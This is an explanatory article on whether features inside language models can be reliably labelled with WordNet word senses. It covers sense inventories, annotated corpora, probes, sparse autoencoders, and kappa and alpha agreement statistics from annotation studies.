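# How reliably can model features be labelled with dictionary word senses?

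## Word senses, WordNet and the features inside language models

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, and it turns each piece of its input into a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained neural networks, look within those numbers for features, which are components that stand for something a person could name. Dictionary senses seem like natural labels for features that become active on some uses of a word but not others. For example, one feature might be active for the "field" where wheat grows and another for the "field" around a magnet. But people who assign dictionary senses to words in real sentences often disagree, so when a feature doesn't match its sense label, the fault may lie with either the feature or the label.

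The labels come from lexicography and computational linguistics, where the work is decades older than today's language models.

### One entry in WordNet

A sense inventory is a fixed list of the meanings of each word. The usual one for English is WordNet, a lexical database from Princeton University. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) treats a word as a pair (f, s), where f is a written form and s is a sense. A form that pairs with more than one sense is polysemous, and two forms that share a sense are synonyms. The database represents each sense by a synset, the set of synonyms that can express it, and usually adds a short definition called a gloss. *A Semantic Concordance* (Miller, Leacock and colleagues, 1993) explains the idea through substitution. "Plank" can replace "board" when someone nails a board across an entrance, and "committee" can replace it when a board announces a dividend, so "board"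 belongs to two synsets.

The word "field" has a longer entry. Open English WordNet, an open continuation of the Princeton database, has seventeen senses for the noun and four for the verb. Eight of the noun senses are these:

| Sense key | Gloss | Some other words in the synset |
|---|---|---|
| field%1:15:00:: | a piece of land cleared of trees and usually enclosed | none |
| field%1:15:02:: | a piece of land prepared for playing a game | playing field, athletic field |
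| field%1:17:00:: | extensive tract of level open land | plain, champaign |
| field%1:09:00:: | a branch of knowledge | discipline, subject, study |
| field%1:04:00:: | a particular kind of commercial enterprise | line of business |
| field%1:26:00:: | a particular environment or walk of life | sphere, domain, arena |
| field%1:14:02:: | all the competitors in a particular contest or sporting event | none |
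| field%1:14:01:: | all of the horses in a particular horse race | none |

The sense key identifies one word in one synset. In the WordNet manual's format, the word comes first, followed by a percent sign and three numbers. The first number gives the part of speech (1 for nouns, 2 for verbs), the second gives the file in which the lexicographers keep the synset, and the third separates senses of the word within that file. The two slots after these numbers are empty for "field". "Field" has six senses in file 15, which holds places, so their third numbers run from 00 to 05.

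WordNet is structured by links between synsets. Miller's list of links includes opposites, parts and wholes (a brim is part of a hat) and, for verbs, manners of doing something (to march is to walk in a certain way). The main link between nouns is "is a kind of". Onlineordbog.dk's *English noun*, a web copy of the entry, lists the farmer's field as a kind of tract, and lawns, campuses and paddy fields as kinds of field. ConceptNet's *en tract (n, location)* lists a tract as a kind of geographical area, and the chain ends at "entity", the top synset in Princeton University's *noun.Tops* (2011).

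Every term in that chain correctly describes the same patch of wheat. In *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) raise the problem that concept hierarchies generally have no mechanism for preferring one level to another. Their example is a picture of a golden delicious, which is also a picture of an apple and of a fruit. Anyone who names a feature after a synset has to choose the level without help from WordNet.

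Distance in the hierarchy is also a poor guide to closeness of meaning. Three of the seventeen senses of "field" have the same parent synset: the horses in a race, the competitors in a contest, and a run of adjacent characters in a computer record. A field of horses is a field of competitors, yet WordNet lists the two senses as siblings. A reader could reasonably choose either one for "the field thinned out at the last fence".

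Linguists use "homonymy" for unrelated meanings that share a form, such as the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Polysemy in the narrow sense is for related meanings, such as the "leaf" of a plant, of a book and of a folding table. Miller's definition of "polysemous" covers both, and WordNet entries don't mark the difference. The difference matters for labelling because it is much easier for a person to tell the two banks apart than to tell a line of business from a walk of life.

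An inventory's granularity is how finely it divides a word's meanings. WordNet divides them finely, especially for verbs. In version 3.0, verbs have an average of 2.17 senses and nouns have 1.24, according to WordNet's *wnstats* manual page. Excluding words with only one sense, the averages are 3.57 and 2.79. These figures understate the number of senses per word in ordinary text, because a rare verb with one sense counts as much as a common verb with many. The verb "field" has one sense for playing as a fielder and another for catching or picking up the ball, and its use in a cricket report will often fit both.

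Other lexicographers divide the noun *field* differently. The University of Colorado's *field-n* lists ten senses. One of them, "plain", covers the wheat field, the open plain, the diamond fields of South Africa and the landing field for aircraft, which WordNet 2.0 treats as four separate senses.

### Text with senses attached

A sense inventory lists the options for each word, but training or testing a system also requires real sentences in which someone has chosen among them. For English, the main collection of such sentences is SemCor. Miller and colleagues started from the Brown Corpus, 500 samples of American writing that researchers at Brown University assembled in 1963 and 1964. Taggers worked through the text word by word, using software that displayed each noun, verb, adjective or adverb in its sentence beside its WordNet synsets. For example, in a sentence where horse and men survive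 and the oxen drown, the options for "horse" were a carpenter's frame, a chess piece, a gymnastic apparatus, heroin and the animal. If the right sense was missing, the tagger left a comment, a lexicographer revised WordNet, and the tagger returned to the word. Because WordNet was revised to fit the corpus during tagging, SemCor can't independently test whether WordNet divides senses well.

Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2017), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, count 352 documents and about 226,000 sense annotations in SemCor, and know of no larger corpus tagged by hand with WordNet senses. According to WordNet's *semcor* documentation, 186 of the files have tags on all four word classes and the other 166 have tags only on verbs. Taggers could give a word several senses when more than one fitted, but did so for only 703 of some 234,000 tagged word forms. Sources disagree about which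 version of WordNet the taggers used. Raganato and colleagues give 1.4, while Sketch Engine's *SemCor* gives 1.6, with a later automatic conversion to 3.0. The sense labels in the 3.0 version therefore depend on that conversion as well as on the taggers.

Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of choosing which sense in an inventory a word has in a given context. Raganato and colleagues assembled the standard English test collection for it by combining five test sets from the Senseval and SemEval competitions. The sets range from 455 to 2,282 annotated words and total 7,253. Because they used different versions of WordNet, Raganato and colleagues converted every label to version 3.0, automatically where the mapping was certain and by hand elsewhere. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) still builds on a corrected later version of the collection.

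Test words have an average of 4.9 candidate senses in SemEval-13, which covers only nouns, and 8.5 in SemEval-07, which covers nouns and verbs. Both figures are far above the averages for the whole dictionary, because words with many senses are common in running text. Each test item has a gold label, the answer counted as correct when scoring a system.

### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector of n numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them with information from other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, written **x**. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for tests, n is 768. Because an activation includes information from the context, the word "field" can have quite different activations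 in sentences about wheat and sentences about magnets.

The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, a single unit of the network that outputs one number. More generally, a feature can be a direction in the space of activations. If **d** is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the dot product **x** · **d** measures how far the activation **x** extends along it.

Single neurons tend to make poor features because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) distinguish polysemantic activations from polysemous words, and suggest that polysemous words may be one natural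 source of polysemantic activations.

Still, polysemy and polysemanticity can each occur without the other. A neuron that fired on both legal citations and knitting patterns would be polysemantic even if no word in those texts had more than one meaning. A feature that fired on the string "field" wherever it occurred would be responding to a polysemous word, but it would consistently detect one spelling. Whether to count that feature as polysemantic depends on whether one expected it to track strings or meanings.

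A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. For word senses, let S be the set of inventory senses of a word and **x** the activation at that word. A common form of linear probe gives sense s the probability

$$p(s \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_s \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_s)}{\sum_{t \in S} \exp(\mathbf{w}_t \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_t)}$$

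where $\mathbf{w}_s$ is a learned vector of n weights for sense s, $b_s$ is a learned offset, and t runs over all the senses in S. Training adjusts the weights and offsets until the gold senses of the training sentences get high probability, and leaves the language model itself alone. The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences that the probe has not seen. High accuracy means that the information is there in a form a simple classifier can read; whether the model makes any use of it is a separate matter. Each $\mathbf{w}_s$ is itself a direction, so a probe yields candidate features that have sense names from the start.

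### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without sense labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. Minegishi and colleagues write the usual design in two steps. The encoder turns an activation into feature strengths:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

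and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here **x** is the activation, with n entries, and $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ is the list of feature strengths, with M entries, where M is much larger than n. The expansion ratio is R = M/n. Minegishi and colleagues use R = 32 by default, which gives 24,576 features for GPT-2 small. $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are learned weight matrices of size M × n and n × M, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets. In the basic version, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Variants include TopK, which keeps only the k largest strengths, and JumpReLU, which sets any strength below a threshold to zero.

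Column i of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ of feature i, and entry $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly that feature is active. The decoder represents each activation as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of feature directions, with most weights equal to zero.

Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$$

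The squared distance between **x** and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ penalises bad reconstruction. The sum of the feature strengths, $\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert_1$, penalises activity, and λ sets the weight of this second penalty relative to the first. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Training must also fix or bound the length of the decoder columns, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the activity penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column.

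The SAE's training loss contains no term for words or meanings. Researchers hope that sparse features will be interpretable, each with a single function, but they have to check this after training. To label a feature with a word sense, a researcher has to compare the text on which it is active with the entries in a sense inventory such as WordNet.

### From the inventory to the name

Take the sentence "She is well known in her field", about an architect, and follow it from the dictionary to a named feature.

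1. The inventory divides the meanings of "field". It may draw lines that the sentence gives no means of settling: here a branch of knowledge, a kind of commercial enterprise and a walk of life all fit.
2. Annotators each choose a sense. They may choose differently, to a degree that researchers measure with statistics such as kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce.
3. A majority vote or an adjudicator fixes the gold label. The label may be a plain mistake, or it may turn a split decision into what looks like a fact.
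4. A researcher scores a probe or a feature against the gold label. The score may charge the feature with an error that belongs to the label.
5. A person or another language model gives the feature a name. The name may claim more than the score supports, as when "field, a branch of knowledge" ends up on a feature that is active on any mention of a university.

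## How agreement between annotators is calculated

Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 sentences, all containing the same word, which has three senses in the inventory. The rows show the senses A chose, and the columns show the senses B chose.

| | B: sense 1 | B: sense 2 | B: sense 3 | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sense 1 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| A: sense 2 | 10 | 20 | 2 | 32 |
| A: sense 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
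| Total for B | 53 | 35 | 12 | 100 |

The annotators chose the same sense in the 40 + 20 + 5 = 65 sentences on the diagonal. Their percentage agreement, also called observed agreement and written $A_o$, is therefore 65%.

### Correcting for chance

Two annotators who picked senses at random, without reading the sentences, would agree half the time on average if the word had two senses, and a third of the time if it had three. They would agree more often if one sense was dominant and they picked it more often. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example where one of two categories covers 95% of the items. Two annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions would be expected to agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the items. Percentage agreement is easy to understand, but it's a poor way to compare words that differ in how many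 senses they have or in how evenly those senses are used.

The kappa family of measures adjusts for this with one formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the annotators' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The coefficients in this family differ in how they estimate $A_e$.

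Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who label the same items. It uses the rate at which each of them chose each sense. If $p_A(k)$ is the share of sentences to which A gave sense k, and $p_B(k)$ is the same for B, then

$$A_e = \sum_k p_A(k)\,p_B(k) = 0.55 \times 0.53 + 0.32 \times 0.35 + 0.13 \times 0.12 \approx 0.419$$

and κ = (0.65 − 0.419) / (1 − 0.419) ≈ 0.40.

Free-marginal kappa doesn't use these rates. It is calculated as if all K senses were equally likely, so $A_e = 1/K$. In the example, it is (0.65 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.475. It can be used when there are too few sentences to estimate how common each sense is.

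### What merging senses does to the example

If annotators confuse two senses, an obvious remedy is to merge them. Merging can only raise percentage agreement or leave it alone, because every pair of labels that matched before still matches. Kappa can go either way:

| Senses merged | Agreement | Chance (Cohen) | Cohen's kappa | Free-marginal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65% | 0.419 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
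| 1 and 2 | 85% | 0.781 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 72% | 0.503 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 and 3 | 73% | 0.554 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

Merging senses 1 and 2 removes the most disagreements, 20 of the 35, but Cohen's kappa falls. The merged sense covers almost 90% of the labels, so the annotators would agree 78% of the time by chance. Kappa then depends on how well they identify sense 3, which they do poorly. A used it 13 times and B 12 times, but they both used it for only five sentences. Merging senses 2 and 3 removes just seven disagreements, but it leaves two senses that are used about equally often and that the annotators separate somewhat better, so kappa rises to 0.44.

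The merges rank differently under free-marginal kappa, with 1 and 2 far ahead, because its chance level is 0.5 for any pair of senses, however uneven. So merging does not always improve reliability, and whether it appears to can depend on the coefficient. Artstein and Poesio add that merging labels afterwards is not equivalent to running a new study with fewer categories. Annotators who see a shorter list might choose differently.

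### More than two annotators

With three or more annotators, some may agree on an item while others don't. Fleiss' kappa counts agreeing pairs. Let N be the number of items, c the number of annotators per item, and $n_{ik}$ the number of annotators who gave item i sense k. Then

$$A_o = \frac{1}{N c (c-1)} \sum_i \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik} - 1), \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of all Nc labels that went to sense k. If two annotators out of three choose the same sense, the item scores 1/3, since one pair in three agrees. Pairwise agreement is higher than the share of items on which everyone agrees, unless every item is either unanimous or split completely, so it's worth checking which of the two a study reports.

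Fleiss' kappa doesn't take into account who gave each label, so it also works when different people label different items, provided that each item gets the same number of labels. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi pools the annotators' label rates before calculating chance agreement. In the example this makes almost no difference (0.3971 for pi and 0.3975 for Cohen's kappa). Artstein and Poesio prefer the pooled version for judging a labelling procedure, because the aim is to learn whether other people following the same guidelines would produce the same labels, while Cohen's kappa concerns the particular people who took part.

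Krippendorff's alpha is the most general of the four measures. It allows any number of annotators, and a researcher can still compute it when some annotators have skipped some items. It also allows some disagreements to count as worse than others. For complete data,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$$D_o = \frac{1}{N c (c-1)} \sum_i \sum_j \sum_k n_{ij}\, n_{ik}\, d_{jk}, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{N c (N c - 1)} \sum_j \sum_k n_j\, n_k\, d_{jk}$$

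where $n_k$ is the total number of labels for sense k and $d_{jk}$ is the distance between senses j and k. $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If every pair of different senses has distance 1, alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa, with a small correction for sample size. The example gives 0.400.

### When every word has its own senses

These formulas assume that every item has the same set of categories. This is true for 100 sentences with the same word, but not for ordinary text, where words such as "field" and "march" have entirely different senses to choose from.

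One way round this is to pool all the words and count each sense of each word as a separate category, but this underestimates chance agreement. Suppose there are 100 words, each with four equally common senses and the same number of sentences. Two annotators choosing at random from a word's four senses would agree a quarter of the time. Pooling puts chance agreement at only 400 × (1/400)² = 0.0025, because it treats annotators as if they were choosing from all 400 senses. If observed agreement is 60%, pooled kappa is 0.60, almost the same as the uncorrected figure, while free-marginal kappa is 0.47.

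For mixed text, the free-marginal version can use a separate K for each item. If item i has $K_i$ candidate senses, expected agreement is the average

$$A_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{1}{K_i}$$

Philippov and colleagues calculated kappa with both pooled and per-item chance agreement for three lexicographers who reviewed 363 difficult test items with between 2 and 49 candidate senses each. Pooled chance was at most 0.017, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.537. Per-item chance, which is $1/K_i$ for an item with $K_i$ candidates, averaged 0.21 and lowered kappa to 0.43. The items had 7.7 candidates on average, but average chance was higher than 1/7.7, or 0.13, because words with two or three senses raise it so much. When they merged related senses and scored the same answers again, average per-item chance rose to 0.37, and kappa was 0.740 with pooled chance and 0.60 with per-item chance. Merging therefore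 still improved kappa by 0.17 under the stricter per-item correction, compared with 0.20 under the pooled one.

The weakness of free-marginal kappa is that K includes senses nobody would use, which inflates the score. In the worked example, adding six irrelevant senses would increase K from three to nine and raise free-marginal kappa from 0.48 to 0.61 with the same labels, while Cohen's kappa would stay at 0.40. This is a realistic concern with WordNet. In *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators* (Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues, 2010), six annotators labelled 100 sentences containing the adjective "long" and used only four of its nine senses.

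Passonneau and colleagues avoided both problems by calculating alpha separately for each of their ten words, so they estimated chance agreement from the actual frequencies of that word's senses. This is probably the best solution where it's feasible, but it requires many sentences per word, and most words in a running text occur only a few times.

### Partial credit

Where annotators may choose more than one sense, as in SemCor, each label is a set of senses. An annotator who picks {1, 2} partly agrees with one who picks {1}, but Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas would treat these as simply different. With alpha, a researcher can treat each set as a category and choose a suitable distance between sets. Artstein and Poesio describe a distance of Passonneau's, which is

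- 0 if the sets are identical
- 1/3 if one set contains the other
- 2/3 if they overlap but neither contains the other
- 1 if they have nothing in common.

An alternative is the Jaccard distance, $1 - |X \cap Y| / |X \cup Y|$, which is the share of all the chosen senses that only one annotator chose. For {1, 2} and {1}, Passonneau's distance is 1/3 and the Jaccard distance is 1/2. For {1, 2} and {2, 3}, both distances are 2/3.

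In one item that Philippov and colleagues reviewed, a rare tumour led to "fundamental insights" into cancer. One lexicographer took "fundamental" to mean concerned with basic principles, another took it to mean far-reaching, and the third selected both senses. With no partial credit, all three pairs of lexicographers disagree completely. Passonneau's distance gives disagreements of 1/3, 1/3 and 1, which average 0.56. With Jaccard distance, the average is 0.67.

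Distances can also reflect how close two senses are. Artstein and Poesio consider the phrase "This gene, called 'gametocide'". One annotator might choose the sense of "call" for naming something and another the sense for ascribing a quality to it. Both senses belong to a broader group of labelling senses. Adding this group to each annotator's answer turns the answers into overlapping sets, so Passonneau's distance between them falls from 1 to 2/3.

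Partial credit doesn't always raise alpha, because it reduces expected disagreement as well as observed disagreement. In the worked example, halving the distance between senses 1 and 2 lowers alpha from 0.40 to 0.38, while halving the distance between senses 2 and 3 raises it to 0.42. The choice of distance can change alpha greatly. In one of Artstein and Poesio's studies, annotators marked the passage to which a word such as "that" referred, and alpha for the same annotations ranged from 0.122 to 0.998, depending on how the distance between passages was measured. Alpha values from two studies are comparable only if the studies used the same distance.

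### Consistency and correctness

These coefficients usually measure agreement between people, but researchers can also use them to measure one person's consistency over time, by comparing labels from two occasions. *ChainNet* (Hall Maudslay, Teufel and colleagues, 2024) reports both. Its annotators labelled how the WordNet senses of a noun relate to each other, for example by metaphor, rather than choosing senses for words in sentences. Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 between annotators, and 0.70 between their old and new labels when they each repeated 100 words after six weeks.

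Annotators can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Two of the annotators thought that "host" in the sense of Communion bread was unrelated to a host at a party. The third had learned at a Catholic school that the bread "hosted" the Holy Spirit, and saw a metaphor, so repeating the task would not bring their answers together. In Passonneau and colleagues' study, one annotator often marked "long" as part of a fixed expression in phrases such as "to take long", where the others chose an ordinary sense. Alpha for "long" was 0.67 with this annotator and 0.80 without. Readers can spot such a habit in a table of each annotator's choices, but not from the coefficient alone. Artstein (2017) recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data as well as to accept or reject an annotation scheme.

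Neither kind of agreement guarantees correctness, because people and language models can both share mistakes. Philippov and colleagues report that on difficult items, three leading models agreed with each other more (average Cohen's kappa 0.788) than the lexicographers did (0.600). They attribute this partly to shared biases. In "negotiation text", all three models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, whereas the lexicographers unanimously chose the activity of negotiating. Kappa can also be low when most labels are correct. If one sense is correct for 95% of sentences, two annotators who assign labels at random in that proportion will each be right about 90% of the time, but the kappa between them will be about zero.

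### What counts as good agreement

The best-known scale for describing kappa in words, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, calls values from 0.2 to 0.4 "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". These cut-offs are conventions that vary by field. According to Artstein and Poesio, the scale is popular in medicine, while computational linguists mostly follow Krippendorff's stricter advice that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as a low standard. Artstein and Poesio favour 0.8 if there has to be a threshold, but doubt that one threshold suits every purpose.

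In the worked example, Cohen's kappa is just below 0.40 and so "fair", free-marginal kappa for the same labels is "moderate", and both fail Krippendorff's test. The sample is also too small to settle on a word. An approximate standard error for Cohen's kappa is

$$\frac{1}{1 - A_e}\sqrt{\frac{A_o(1 - A_o)}{N}} \approx 0.08$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.56, covering most of both bands.

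## How often annotators choose the same WordNet sense

Most agreement studies have to pay several people to label the same sentences, so they tend to be small. Ng, Lim and Foo (1999), in *A Case Study on Inter-Annotator Agreement for Word Sense Disambiguation*, got a much larger sample by using two existing corpora that overlapped, SemCor and the DSO corpus. The DSO corpus has about 192,800 sentences from the Brown Corpus and the *Wall Street Journal*, each with a WordNet sense for one of 121 common nouns or 70 common verbs. Different teams labelled the two corpora, so the Brown Corpus sentences that appear in both have two independent labels.

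The corpora didn't always divide the text in the same places. Ng and colleagues matched sentences automatically if they were identical apart from full stops and hyphens, and checked other likely matches by hand. They also converted the DSO labels from WordNet 1.5 to WordNet 1.6, the version in the SemCor release they used. This left 30,315 sentences.

The two teams chose the same sense in 57% of cases (58% for nouns and 56% for verbs). Ng and colleagues calculated kappa for each word and averaged over words, which gave 0.30 for nouns, 0.35 for verbs and 0.32 overall. Verbs probably have the higher kappa because they have more senses, which makes chance agreement less likely. In the half of the words that Ng and colleagues analysed further, the nouns had 7.6 senses on average and the verbs 12.8.

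Agreement was far below average for some words. The teams agreed on only 38% of the 111 sentences with the noun "change", and kappa was −0.09, slightly worse than chance. A negative kappa suggests that the teams had different habits, such as one regularly using a sense that the other avoided.

Ng and colleagues left out sentences for which the DSO annotators decided no WordNet sense applied, which probably raised these agreement figures. The conversion between versions may have lowered them by turning some matching labels into different ones.

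A probe that perfectly reproduced the DSO team's choices would score 57% on these sentences if SemCor supplied the gold labels. The 43% disagreement rate can't be applied to all of SemCor, because the 191 words are common ones with many senses, while SemCor also labels plenty of words with only one or two.

### Why the first Senseval did better

For the first Senseval competition, in 1998, the organisers hired professional lexicographers to label 8,455 instances of 35 words with senses from the Hector dictionary. The lexicographers worked independently and could assign more than one sense to an instance, with partial credit for answers that overlapped. Another lexicographer settled any differences.

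The organisers then scored each lexicographer's original answers for each word against the settled labels. The scores ranged from 88% to 100%, and only five of the 122 were below 95%. When the organisers repeated the whole process on a sample of the words, the old and new labels matched about 95% of the time.

The first set of scores overstates how often two lexicographers agreed, because each lexicographer's answers helped determine the settled labels. If two lexicographers differ on 10% of instances and the arbiter sides with each of them half the time, both score 95% even though they agreed on only 90%. The repeat doesn't have this problem, but it measures how reliable a procedure with arbitration is, and a single annotator would be less reliable.

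Agreement was still much higher than between SemCor and DSO. Ng and colleagues suggest that this was because the annotators were experts and Hector has fuller entries with more examples. They also cite a study by Jean Véronis, in which untrained people agreed poorly on senses, as evidence that ordinary readers don't need such fine distinctions to understand a text.

*Detection of Non-recorded Word Senses in English and Swedish* (Lautenschlager, Hengchen and colleagues, 2024) found example sentences for only 28% of WordNet senses. In the main dictionary of contemporary Swedish, every sense had examples, with an average of 3.4. An annotator using WordNet often has only a definition of around 56 characters and a few synonyms to go on.

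Senseval-1 differed from the SemCor and DSO projects in its dictionary, annotators and procedure, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. Its results also don't transfer to the standard English test collection, which starts with Senseval-2 and is labelled entirely with WordNet senses.

### Ten words and the same annotators

Rebecca Passonneau's group compared words while keeping the dictionary and the annotators roughly constant. They took their sentences from the American National Corpus for the MASC (Manually Annotated Sub-Corpus) project. In the pilot, reported in *Making Sense of Word Sense Variation* (Passonneau, Salleb-Aouissi and Ide, 2009), six undergraduates labelled 50 occurrences of each of ten words. The students used the same software and guidelines, and all had done this kind of work before. In 2010, Passonneau and colleagues followed up with 100 new sentences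 per word and five or six annotators from the same pool, who had to choose a single sense.

| Word | WordNet senses | Alpha in 2009 | Alpha in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| time (noun) | 10 | not reported | 0.68 |
| long (adjective) | 9 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| work (noun) | 7 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| fair (adjective) | 10 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| land (noun) | 11 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| quiet (adjective) | 6 | not reported | 0.49 |
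| show (verb) | 12 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| tell (verb) | 8 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| know (verb) | 11 | not reported | 0.37 |
| say (verb) | 11 | not reported | 0.37 |

Only "time" and "long" reached an alpha of 0.67, the minimum Krippendorff accepts for tentative conclusions. Alpha for "fair", "land" and "show" rose by about 0.2 between the two rounds. Practice could explain the rise, but the second round used different sentences and some different annotators, and 50 sentences is a small sample.

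Agreement varied much more between words than between annotators. In the pilot, Passonneau and colleagues calculated how well each annotator agreed with the other five across all ten words. The average was 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the annotator furthest from the average scored 0.32. So carelessness by one or two students can't explain why the annotators agreed so much more on "long" than on "land".

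Some sentences are easy to label even when alpha is only 0.26. All six annotators labelled "land" as a territory occupied by a nation in a sentence calling India "a land where" daily life overlays mysteries. In a sentence about a speaker whose family had five acres of land against a hillside, three chose extensive landed property, two chose the location of real estate, and one chose the solid part of the earth's surface.

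It's less clear whether having more senses makes a word harder to label. In the 2010 study, alpha had a correlation of −0.38 with the number of senses listed and −0.56 with the number annotators actually used. Passonneau and colleagues conclude that the length of the list doesn't explain the variation, and annotators did agree less on "quiet", with six senses, than on "time", with ten. But with only ten words, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the data can't rule out a moderate effect.

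In *Multiplicity and word sense*, Passonneau, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2012) collected labels for 1,000 sentences, 100 for each of ten words, from trained annotators and from untrained workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They then used a statistical method to infer the correct sense from various combinations of labels. They found tentative evidence that success in inferring the sense depended on the quality of the set of labels rather than on the number of annotators or whether they were trained.

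Crowd workers can label easy words very accurately. In an experiment by Snow and colleagues, cited in the 2009 paper, a majority vote of three Mechanical Turk workers was 99% accurate on 177 sentences containing "president". But "president" had only three senses, so we shouldn't expect the same accuracy on "say".

### Three lexicographers and 363 disputed items

The MASC annotators were students, but in 2026 Philippov and colleagues tested professional lexicographers with WordNet while making lexEN, their corrected version of the standard English test collection. They started with 4,917 items, each a word with at least two candidate senses, and ran eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all of them. They then picked out the 363 items where at least six variants rejected the existing label.

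Three lexicographers reviewed all 363. For each one, they saw the word in context and every WordNet sense for that word and part of speech, with definitions and examples. They could choose the best sense or decline to answer, giving a reason such as a missing sense or a defective sentence. They worked independently and didn't know the existing label.

| Lexicographers | Same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
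| RF and PW | 57.3% | 0.567 (Cohen) |
| RF and PH | 46.8% | 0.461 (Cohen) |
| PW and PH | 59.0% | 0.585 (Cohen) |
| All three | 35.5% | 0.537 (Fleiss) |

The lexicographers saw only items whose labels conflicted with model predictions, so these figures don't estimate agreement on ordinary text. If the lexicographers had all agreed on the other 4,554 items, the three-way rate for the whole collection would be about 95%. The true rate is presumably lower, but measuring it would require a random sample.

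The interface may also have influenced the answers. To make long lists easier to use, it highlighted the senses that an earlier annotator or an automatic system had identified as plausible, without showing which of the two had suggested each sense. The lexicographers had been warned that the right sense might not be highlighted. If they still favoured the highlighted senses, they may have agreed more than they would have with a plain list. Philippov and colleagues didn't measure this effect, and say that a second review without highlights would settle the question. PH, one of the three lexicographers, also co-wrote the paper.

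At least two lexicographers chose the same sense on 307 of the 363 items, or 85%, so the disagreement was less complete than the three-way figure of 35.5% makes it look. No answer had a majority on 29 items, and at least two lexicographers declined on the remaining 27.

Many disagreements were about whether WordNet had a suitable sense. On 72 items, almost a third of those without a unanimous answer, at least one lexicographer declined to choose a sense while another chose one. For example, one sentence tells the reader to type into an "input field". Two lexicographers declined because WordNet has no sense of "input" for entering text into a computer, and the third chose the sense for a signal going into an electronic system. One lexicographer was more willing than the others to decide that no sense applied. Ng and colleagues' 57% figure excludes many disagreements of this kind, because they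 had dropped the sentences that the DSO team declined to label.

Three-way agreement was highest for adverbs (59%), followed by nouns (37%), adjectives (33%) and verbs (30%). Agreement fell as the number of candidate senses grew, from 52.5% for words with two candidates to 27% for words with eight or more. Pooled Fleiss' kappa also fell, from 0.65 to 0.48. But if the chance level is set to 1/K, where K is the number of candidate senses, kappa is roughly 0.3 for two candidates and 0.4 for eight or more, which reverses the order.

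That correction favours long lists, so it doesn't show that long lists are easier. But much of the apparent advantage of short lists is due to chance. This may partly explain why Passonneau and colleagues found no clear effect of list length after correcting for chance word by word.

### Language models as annotators

Philippov and colleagues also compared the lexicographers with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 on the 307 items where two lexicographers had agreed on a sense. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.60 between two lexicographers and 0.55 between a lexicographer and a model. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it disappeared when they scored the same answers with broader senses. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth annotator reduced Fleiss' kappa from 0.600 to 0.572.

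Part of the gap may be due to the choice of items. An item counted only if at least two lexicographers had chosen the same sense, which guarantees some agreement among the lexicographers but none between them and the models. On all 363 items, kappa among the lexicographers was 0.54.

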